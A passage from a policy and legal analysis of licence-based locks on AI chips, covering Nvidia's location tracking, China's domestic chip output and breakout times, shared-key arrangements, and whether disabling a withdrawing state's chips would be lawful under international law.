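In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about it.

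Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not neutral, but other evidence supports his account. Researchers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 that use signal delay. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a trivial sum for Nvidia. The industry has a stronger case on timing and on how well the checks would work against determined smugglers.

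In December 2025 Nvidia introduced its own tracker, Fleet Intelligence, a free service that lets customers monitor their chips, and said that it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The service uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

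On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the service compulsory for *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The Commerce Department will be able to use the results in its audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the department had announced rules on remote access, which also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

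*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive whose company serves customers in Malaysia, who complained that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for chips. Businesses will accept monitoring in exchange for access to chips, at least when the monitor can't stop their machines.

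At the Senate hearing three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. He has not published its terms. If it covered exported chips and the chips enforced the licences, the United States would be asking foreign buyers to accept the kind of control China suspected in 2025.

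### Two disputes over Microsoft

Business software offers some evidence of how customers react when a supplier cuts them off. On July 18, 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A few days later Nayara lost access to its Microsoft email and Teams accounts. It had paid for these services, and neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services on July 30. By then Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

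Several Indian ministers publicly switched to software from the Indian company Zoho that autumn. The Nayara affair may have encouraged them, but India was also in a tariff dispute with the United States, and its government was urging people to buy Indian products.

Accounts differ on the other episode. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. It acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but did not say who had decided on it. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned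 company.

In both cases, a company subject to the laws of many countries had to decide what sanctions obliged it to do, and its customers bore the consequences even without a kill switch. A chipmaker that issued operating licences would face the same problem, so a treaty would have to exempt licence renewals from its members' sanctions laws.

Both customers found alternatives quickly because email and office software are easy to replace. Advanced AI chips are hard to replace, so a government that feared a cut-off would have to prepare years ahead by stockpiling chips or supporting its own chipmakers. Those preparations would also shorten its breakout time. If a member fears a lock enough to prepare for it, the lock may delay that member less by the time it is used.

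### The objections and the best replies

A government's most basic worry is that foreigners could shut down computers that its hospitals, banks or power grid rely on. A baseline ruleset, which lets locked chips keep doing ordinary work, would protect most of these services. But supporting a whole country's hospitals and banks this way would leave many chips working, and a departing state's engineers would try to combine them for forbidden training.

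Spying is a separate concern, because a chip can send information abroad while working normally. Location checks carry fairly little risk of this, since they don't expose the data a chip processes. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, so customers can read the code they install. But the service monitors the chips' health as well as their location, and a rival could use records of when chips are busy to work out when a laboratory was training a large model. The records needed to verify a treaty would reveal far more, which is why some proposals call for a neutral data centre.

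Reber's main argument was that hackers might take over a control meant for governments. The danger depends on how the control works. With a kill switch, someone who stole the key could turn off every chip that obeyed it. With a licence that must be renewed, the thief could only issue extra licences, which would keep chips running when they should stop. To shut the chips down, an attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licences ran out, or destroy the only copy of the key.

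Nvidia's present chips are already subject to some outside control. The H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Chinese buyers have to trust that the firmware does what the company says. Adding a licence would increase this dependence.

The objection with the most evidence is that a government could abuse chip licences for unrelated purposes. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, during trade negotiations with China. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling the chip there. A government that treats chip sales this way might treat chip licences the same way. Ukraine's trouble with Starshield suggests that even a friendly state can face sudden limits without learning who ordered them.

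Requiring published reasons for each refusal would make abuse embarrassing but not impossible. It would be more reassuring if no government could refuse a licence on its own.

Finally, the burdens are unequal. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's new requirement applies to cloud companies outside the United States, so American data centres face neither. Supporters can reply that foreign buyers get something in return. The first text of the bill (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) said that tracking might allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. The Malaysian example suggests that some buyers would accept that deal. China has less reason to, since Congress is preparing to deny it the best chips whether or not anyone can track them.

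A treaty could apply the same rules to every country and still be unequal. For example, fitting locks only to new chips would favour the United States, because it probably has the most old chips.

### Sharing the keys

Two arrangements might make foreign control easier to accept. Several governments could hold the keys, so that a state's chips would stop only if most of those governments refused a licence. Alternatively, the United States and China could each be able to stop the other's chips, as in the mutual kill switches that MIRI's researchers considered.

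| Objection | If most keyholders must refuse | If the US and China can each stop the other's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Control of vital services | One hostile government could not cut them off, but a bloc could | One hostile government could cut them off |
| Spying | Little help | Little help, though both sides take the risk |
| Hacking | An attacker would have to disrupt several keyholders to stop the chips | An attacker would need only one of the two switches |
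| Abuse for other ends | Strong protection for a state with friends among the keyholders | Some protection, through fear of retaliation |
| Unequal burdens | Depends on who holds the keys | Equal powers for two countries and none for the rest |

Shared keys address China's objections better than reciprocal switches do, but China would still care who held the other keys. If five governments held keys and three were American allies, Beijing might see little difference between the group and Washington. Adding Chinese allies would reassure Beijing, but if they would always renew China's licences, the lock would not delay China after it left the agreement. Nor would the lock delay the United States if American allies would always renew its licences. The system needs keyholders that both powers would trust while they were members and that would refuse a licence to either one after it withdrew,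 and there may not be many such governments.

Reciprocal switches would avoid that search, but a mutual shutdown could still harm one country more than the other. If American companies and armed forces relied more heavily on AI than Chinese ones did, the United States would lose more and might refuse an arrangement that China considered fair.

### What Washington would accept

American politicians have so far proposed these controls for other countries' computers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Under a reciprocal treaty, a data centre in Virginia would also need licences, and the Chinese government would have a say in granting them.

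Washington's treatment of Chinese equipment suggests that it would resist using technology that a foreign government could control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned the sale of internet-connected cars containing certain Chinese or Russian technology, and the first restrictions apply to 2027 models. One of its reasons was that a foreign government might be able to control the cars remotely. The department published no proof that China had done this to American drivers, but it considered the possibility serious enough to justify a ban. The Chinese regulator reasoned similarly about the H20.

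The United States has been more willing to accept foreign monitoring. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years, while Americans watched a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. Each government let the other's inspectors check what left a military plant, but neither gave them the power to shut the plant down.

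## China's own chip production as a limit on exit cost

A state that loses its licences loses at most what its governed chips are worth to it, and it loses less if it can do the same work another way. It might make new chips, switch to old or hidden chips that never had a licence mechanism, or improve its algorithms so that the work needs fewer chips. A more secure licence mechanism would not prevent this, because none of these options requires breaking it.

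China is the most important case because it designs and makes its own AI chips, though far fewer than Nvidia sells.

### What China makes

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips' combined computing power equals that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents.

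Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. Leading AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies outside China dominate the supply. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before US export controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by type of memory. The last column is a rough conversion that counts each 950 chip as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C.

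| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, available in China | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

If China left an agreement and could no longer get foreign memory, it could still make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. But three-quarters of that capacity would come from the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the stage of inference where slow memory matters least. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would provide only about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

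Even that figure may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

Processors are less scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

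Many of the chips on those wafers don't work, because a large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips made by the same process would. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre processors in the 910C would work, and 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre ones in the 950. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the effect of size on yield helps to explain why Huawei made its newer processors smaller.

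SMIC also has to work without EUV machines, probably until at least 2030. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

Other Chinese companies add to the total. JPMorgan analysts expect Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 chips from SMIC in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. That estimate doesn't include the chips' computing power, and Cambricon competes with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

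Conversions to H100-equivalents probably overstate the performance of Chinese chips. The standard method, explained in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, compares peak operations per second and ignores memory and software. Epoch AI's total implies that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, but researchers at DeepSeek put its performance at 0.6 of an H100's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but returned to Nvidia chips without completing a training run.

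### What China already has

A state that leaves the agreement can also use any chips the licensing scheme missed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. The figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total.

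Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies and another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million, or 17 per cent, belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate to the legal stock gives China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of them smuggled.

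ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gave a lower estimate of 452,000. The two estimates are closer on the number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes that more of them were recent, powerful models. Both are uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent.

Estimates of China's share of world computing power also differ, mainly because they measure different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China. An earlier Epoch AI count of only large chip clusters put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025.

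Legal imports from Nvidia have been erratic. China bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the American ban of April 2025. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, attributes Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue in China, $2.4 billion, to licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Faisal attributed it to less advanced chips. If Betz is right and the chips cost about $30,000 each, China got roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's forecast includes no further sales of these chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

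A treaty would probably register most legally bought chips. Smuggled chips would be harder to register because they have passed through middlemen and their owners are used to hiding them. If only 15 per cent of the smuggled chips stayed hidden, China would have about 100,000 ungoverned H100-equivalents. Foreign governments might not know the number. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like identity checks on customers.

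### An illustrative rebuild

Suppose a state leaves an agreement and loses one million governed chips. It keeps 100,000 ungoverned ones and makes 300,000 a year, all in H100-equivalents. These numbers are illustrative. To get back to half a million chips, half of what it lost, it needs:

(500,000 − 100,000) ÷ 300,000 a year = 1.33 years, or 16 months

The table shows how long the state would need to match what 500,000 chips could do on the day it left. Better algorithms shorten that time, and the last column uses the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assumed.

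| Chips made each year | No algorithmic progress | Computation needed halves each year | Computation needed falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 28 months | 18 months |
| 120,000 | 40 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 16 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 880,000 | 5 months | 4 months | 4 months |

The row for 120,000 roughly matches Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM, and the row for 880,000 matches its whole output. Access to foreign memory could therefore shorten the delay from over three years to about five months.

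The table assumes constant output, but the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a state's own output had long grown at that rate and kept doing so after it left, the state would replace half of all the chips it had ever made in about five months. This holds for an industry of any size, because at that growth rate most of the chips in existence are recent.

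The remaining parties would be growing too. At the worldwide growth rate, their annual chip purchases would more than triple during the 16 months the state needed to recover half its loss.

How much the delay matters also depends on the size of the training run. Licences would do little to stop a state from crossing a low compute limit, but they could seriously delay a very large run. The state's 100,000 ungoverned chips alone would still pass the EU's threshold in three days. If the state added 300,000 chips a year, it would reach 10^27 operations in five to six months, compared with 26 days if it had kept all its chips. Reaching 10^28 would take two years instead of eight months.

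### Where enforcement fails first

Chips outside the scheme also become harder to find as violations require less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten asked which of three tasks in an AI agreement would fail first as this happens: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, or finding chips that are already hidden. They concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first, with a sharp decline below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

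A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, software for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

The 10,000 figure rests on that single test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't involve owners who were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

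A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, the limit in the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. If the computation needed for the same work fell by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years, work that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25, and the same site could finish it in a month. To prevent that, the parties would have to lower their limit a hundredfold and search for much smaller sites.

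Controls on new chips should last longer, because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. But a state that already has an ordinary chip factory would not need a secret one after withdrawing.

### Putting the lock in Chinese chips

A treaty could require Huawei to build the licence mechanism into its own chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, data centres and AI chips that lack the mechanism. The register would make it harder for a member to stockpile these chips before leaving the treaty.

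Inspectors would have to follow each chip from the wafer through testing and packaging to a data centre, and small gaps would matter. Missing 1 per cent of SMIC's advanced wafers in 2026, for example, would leave 600 wafers a month untracked. If each wafer held 140 processors of the size used in the Ascend 950 and a third of them worked, those wafers would supply 14,000 two-processor chips a month, or about 7,000 H100-equivalents.

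The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 uses four stacks of HBM, so inspectors could check the number of registered chips against the number of stacks made. This wouldn't work for the 950PR, because its memory resembles the kind used in phones and laptops.

China would have other reasons to refuse. Inspectors who traced every memory stack would learn where Huawei gets its HBM, which American officials want to know so they can enforce their export controls. China might therefore want those controls relaxed before it opened its factories.

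The mechanism would keep working in finished chips after China left, but the factories could make new chips without it. If workers load the authorisers' public keys during assembly, they could load Chinese keys instead from the first day after exit. If the key is part of the chip's wiring, as in Petrie's embedded design, the factory would need new photomasks to print the altered wiring, and partly made chips would still have the old key.

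That would add a delay of roughly five to eight months. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished Ascend chip, while JPMorgan's analysts put the time from processor wafer to finished module at about eight. In the illustrative case, the delay would stretch the 16-month recovery to between 21 and 24 months. The state could prepare the new plates in secret, but it would still have to wait for the chips. Losing ASML's servicing might then slow the factories, though probably not within the first few months.

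### Exposure in other countries

The United States would be in almost the opposite position to China. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or over 14 million H100-equivalents. Five per cent of 14 million is 700,000, which is more than the central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. If that many H100-equivalents stayed outside a licensing scheme, the United States could use them to perform 10^27 operations in about six weeks.

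But the United States would struggle to replace the chips it lost, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan using Dutch machines. CNAS (2026) found that chip production already limits how fast American companies can expand, and that new factories take years to build. American exit cost would therefore depend mainly on how many old chips the scheme covered, while China's would depend more on what its factories could produce.

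Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed as that of the United States to disruptions in chip supply. That estimate covers chips of every kind, so a general trade embargo might hurt China more than losing its AI licences would.

Countries such as Germany and France have few AI chips and little prospect of making their own. Such a state would be in the table's top row and would have to wait for better algorithms or find a foreign seller. China might sell to it, but Huawei can't yet make enough chips for the Chinese market.

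A few middle powers could retaliate through the supply chain. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs, and the Netherlands controls ASML's exports. Most other middle powers could not retaliate this way, so licences would constrain them far more than the United States or China, even though those two are much more likely to win an AI race.

### Whether licences would speed self-sufficiency

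As the H20 dispute suggested, fear of foreign control gives a government a reason to favour its own chipmakers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) describes strong incentives for Chinese policymakers to build a fully self-reliant supply chain.

Chinese suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80 per cent of domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The research firm TrendForce expected them to supply about half of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, while analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* suggested a much larger share. But market share is a poor guide to self-sufficiency because it also rises when Nvidia sells less.

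Export controls already give China most of the incentive to make its own chips that a licensing treaty would. Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024, and the American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC at all, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A treaty would add to already intense pressure, and more money would not quickly provide the memory and EUV machines that Huawei lacks.

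A treaty that gave Chinese companies reliable access to better chips under licence might slow Huawei down. Huawei's software improves when leading AI developers use it and report problems, and many of them still prefer Nvidia. But Beijing could limit purchases of licensed chips to protect Huawei, especially if it had little say over the keys.

Ansari warns that chipmaking is becoming less concentrated, which makes hardware controls less practical, and governed chips are unlikely to be in wide use before 2032. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 if memory production grows very fast. At 12 million a year, Huawei could replace a million locked chips in a month, although by then China would probably have many more than a million chips that could be locked.

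## Whether remotely disabling a former party's chips would be lawful

Even if a lockout would seriously delay a state that left an AI agreement, the remaining parties might not be able to impose it lawfully. No international court has ruled on anything similar, so its legality depends on general rules about treaties, intervention and the use of force.

Suppose State A joins an agreement and runs a million governed chips in its own data centres. Some of them train AI models, and others serve banks and hospitals. Years later, A gives 12 months' notice under the exit clause, obeys the rules until the last day and leaves. The agreement doesn't mention what happens to the chips afterwards. The remaining parties hold the keys and consider three responses:

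- They stop renewing A's operating licences.
- They send a command that disables the chips for 60 days.
- They send a command that destroys the chips.

The refusal to renew is probably lawful. The 60-day shutdown probably isn't, and destroying the chips almost certainly isn't.

### What A agreed to when it joined

A accepted the locks when it joined, and a state's consent can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. Under Article 20 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the consent must be valid and the act must stay within its limits. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote these State Responsibility Articles to set out when a state breaks international law and what follows. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

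A would argue that its consent ended with its membership. In one of the commission's examples, which supports A, a state that agrees to host foreign troops for a fixed period has not agreed to host them afterwards. The commission also requires a state to have actually expressed its consent, so other states can't presume that it would have agreed if asked.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) also favours A. Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The remaining parties could argue, though weakly, that they may go on using the keys they held before A left, because the same article preserves any "right, obligation or legal situation" that arose from carrying out the treaty before the exit. The argument is weak because making A accept shutdown commands looks very much like making it go on performing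 the treaty.

If the treaty did allow shutdowns after exit, A could not simply revoke its consent. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave on the treaty's own terms or with the agreement of all the parties, and those terms may keep some duties in force after it leaves. It probably wouldn't help A to argue that it signed only because the others threatened to cut off its supply of chips. Article 52 voids treaties that a state signed under an unlawful threat of force, and lawyers generally don't extend it to economic pressure.

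### Refusing to renew the licences

The closest precedent for non-renewal comes from the American campaign against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The US stopped its economic aid in 1981, later cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent, and banned trade with the country in 1985. *International Economic Law* (Hofmann, Kokott and colleagues, 1993) records that Nicaragua admitted some of these steps were lawful individually but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1986, holding that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific duty requires it to continue.

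A would point out that non-renewal stops chips it has paid for, whereas an exporter who stops deliveries leaves the goods already sold in working order. This difference probably doesn't make non-renewal unlawful, because failing to act is a wrong only if a state had a duty to act. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases both sides, so A's exit ends the others' duty to issue licences as well as A's duty to obey the limits. The others also send nothing into A's territory. The International Law Commission calls conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation *retorsion*, and gives embargoes as an example.

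Other treaties could still make disabling the chips unlawful. The court found that the American trade ban of 1985 breached a friendship treaty with Nicaragua, but not the general rule against intervention. A might have made similar promises in trade or investment treaties.

The remaining parties would also have to wait until A's notice ran out before refusing it licences. A is a member until then, so refusing earlier would breach the agreement. Even moving A to shorter licences during its last year would be risky unless the agreement allowed it.

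### Sending a shutdown command

A shutdown command acts on machines inside A's borders. In UN talks on cyber security that ended in 2025, governments agreed that sovereignty covers their jurisdiction over computer infrastructure on their territory. They did not agree whether violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, list Brazil, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore among the states that consider such a violation unlawful in itself.

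Braverman set out Britain's position as attorney general in a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She argued that the general concept of sovereignty is too unclear to support a separate rule for cyber operations. Most states have rejected this view, according to Lawfare. The discussion continues in a new United Nations forum, where Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, said that clarifying how the law applies in practice would be central to the forum's work.

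A could probably win even on the British view, because Britain accepts that international law forbids a state from using coercion to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held by 12 votes to 3 that the US had broken this rule by arming and training the contra rebels. Braverman argued that coercion can include depriving a state of control over such matters, even if nobody forces it to take a particular decision. Her examples included disabling hospital computers and disrupting the systems behind lending and insurance. She was discussing covert operations, but announcing a shutdown publicly would hardly make it less coercive.

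The remaining parties might answer that superintelligence endangers everyone, so A isn't free to decide for itself whether to build it. But A has left the treaty that limited its AI, and although A is still bound by general international law, no general rule yet limits AI training. When the US made a similar complaint about Nicaragua's military build-up, the International Court of Justice replied that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, A would be free to carry out its training runs unless a ban on superintelligence had become customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty.

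A could show who disabled its chips more easily than many victims of cyber operations can show who attacked them. A governed chip accepts only signed commands, so the signature would identify the keyholder as the sender, unless someone had stolen the key.

### When a shutdown becomes force

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Governments haven't agreed on how harmful a cyber operation must be to count as force. Brazil, Britain, Finland and the Netherlands wanted the UN talks to adopt language on this threshold, but Israel and Russia resisted, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher.

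A common approach is to compare an operation's effects with those of ordinary weapons. If a command destroyed a million of A's chips, worth $30,000 each, A would lose $30 billion. A missile attack that did the same damage would undoubtedly count as force, and the absence of an explosion is a poor reason to treat the command differently. A command that left the chips physically intact but erased the secret keys they need to start would be harder to classify, although A would lose just as much.

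A 60-day shutdown of a former party's chips would probably not count as a use of force if the chips recovered undamaged. It might count as one if failing hospital systems or power cuts killed people. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones. The former party could claim a right to fight back in self-defence only if the shutdown was an armed attack.

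### Countermeasures need an earlier wrong

A *countermeasure* is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a wrong. In one dispute, France refused to let an American airline change aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The US responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal upheld the suspension because it was not clearly disproportionate.

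Under the State Responsibility Articles, as the International Law Commission explains them, a state that takes countermeasures must meet several conditions:

- It must be responding to an earlier wrong by the state it targets.
- Its aim must be to make that state comply, and not to punish it.
- It should choose measures that it can reverse, and must end them once the other state complies.
- The measures must be in proportion to the injury.
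- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must first demand that the other state comply. It must normally also give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before doing so.

A shutdown after a lawful exit fails the first condition. A followed the rules until it left, and the treaty gave it the right to leave. However alarming its plans are, it has committed no wrong that the remaining parties can demand it stop or repair, so they lack the most obvious legal ground for using a kill switch against it.

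The remaining parties might challenge the exit, for example by arguing that A did not face the "extraordinary events" the clause requires. If they were right, A would still be a member. But clauses of this type let the leaving state judge the events, and governments never settled whether even North Korea's one-day notice was valid. The commission warns that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk. If A had left lawfully, the states that shut down its chips would be in breach.

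### If A had cheated before it left

If A secretly trained a forbidden model during its last year as a member, it would still be responsible for that after leaving. It would have to end the violation and repair the harm, which might mean deleting the model and letting inspectors confirm the deletion.

The remaining parties could then temporarily disable chips to press A to comply. Once A had complied, they would have to switch the chips back on, even if A planned to train a similar model the next day, because A had left the agreement and the new model would not break any rule.

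The remaining parties would also have to keep the shutdown proportionate. In a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube, Hungary abandoned its share of the work and Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate, even though Hungary was in breach. Disabling a million chips because of one forbidden model might fail for the same reason. Disabling only the clusters that had trained it would be legally safer.

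Countermeasures are available mainly to states injured by the wrongful act. When one member cheats on a treaty that limits dangerous technology, every other member can lose its reason for restraint, so each of them could probably claim to be injured. Article 54 of the State Responsibility Articles leaves open what uninjured states may do.

| Response | After a lawful exit | After an exit that leaves a breach unrepaired |
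|---|---|---|
| Stop renewing licences | Probably lawful, unless another treaty forbids it | Probably lawful, with countermeasures as a possible defence if another treaty forbids it |
| Disable the chips for 60 days | Probably unlawful | Possibly lawful, if proportionate |
| Destroy the chips | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful, because it is irreversible and probably force |

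A would also be in breach if it left without notice, or if it ignored a duty to hand over its chips before leaving, like the one in the MIRI draft. Such a duty is useful even against a state that refuses to obey it, because countermeasures are allowed only in response to an earlier wrong, and the refusal would be one.

If a member has seriously broken the treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention also allows the others to suspend the treaty in their relations with that member by unanimous agreement. Their duty to supply it with licences would then end before its notice of withdrawal had run out. They would normally have to announce the suspension three months ahead, but the convention allows less time in cases of special urgency.

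### Necessity and self-defence

A state can plead *necessity* even if the other state has done nothing wrong. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters and began to pollute the coast. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

The International Law Commission allows a plea of necessity only if the act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state also can't rely on necessity if it helped to cause the danger, which could be a problem for governments whose own companies had raced to build advanced AI.

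The remaining parties' best argument would be the scale of the possible harm. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But judges would want evidence about what A was doing. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. The commission accepts some scientific uncertainty, provided that the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the danger. It would be hard to prove how dangerous superintelligence would be, since experts disagree, and even harder to prove that A was about to build it.

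The option of not renewing A's licences is a more practical obstacle to a plea of necessity. Necessity is no excuse if a lawful alternative exists, even a slower or more expensive one. If the remaining parties can let the licences lapse, they will struggle to show that they also had to send a shutdown command. They would have a better case if A had enough stored allowance to finish a dangerous training run before its licences expired, though they might still owe A compensation.

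Self-defence is an even weaker justification. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an attack. Some governments accept that a state may act before an imminent attack. They often cite the US secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid in 1837 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the recent UN talks, Singapore, New Zealand and Thailand supported self-defence against imminent cyberattacks, while Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution about applying the right to cyber operations at all.

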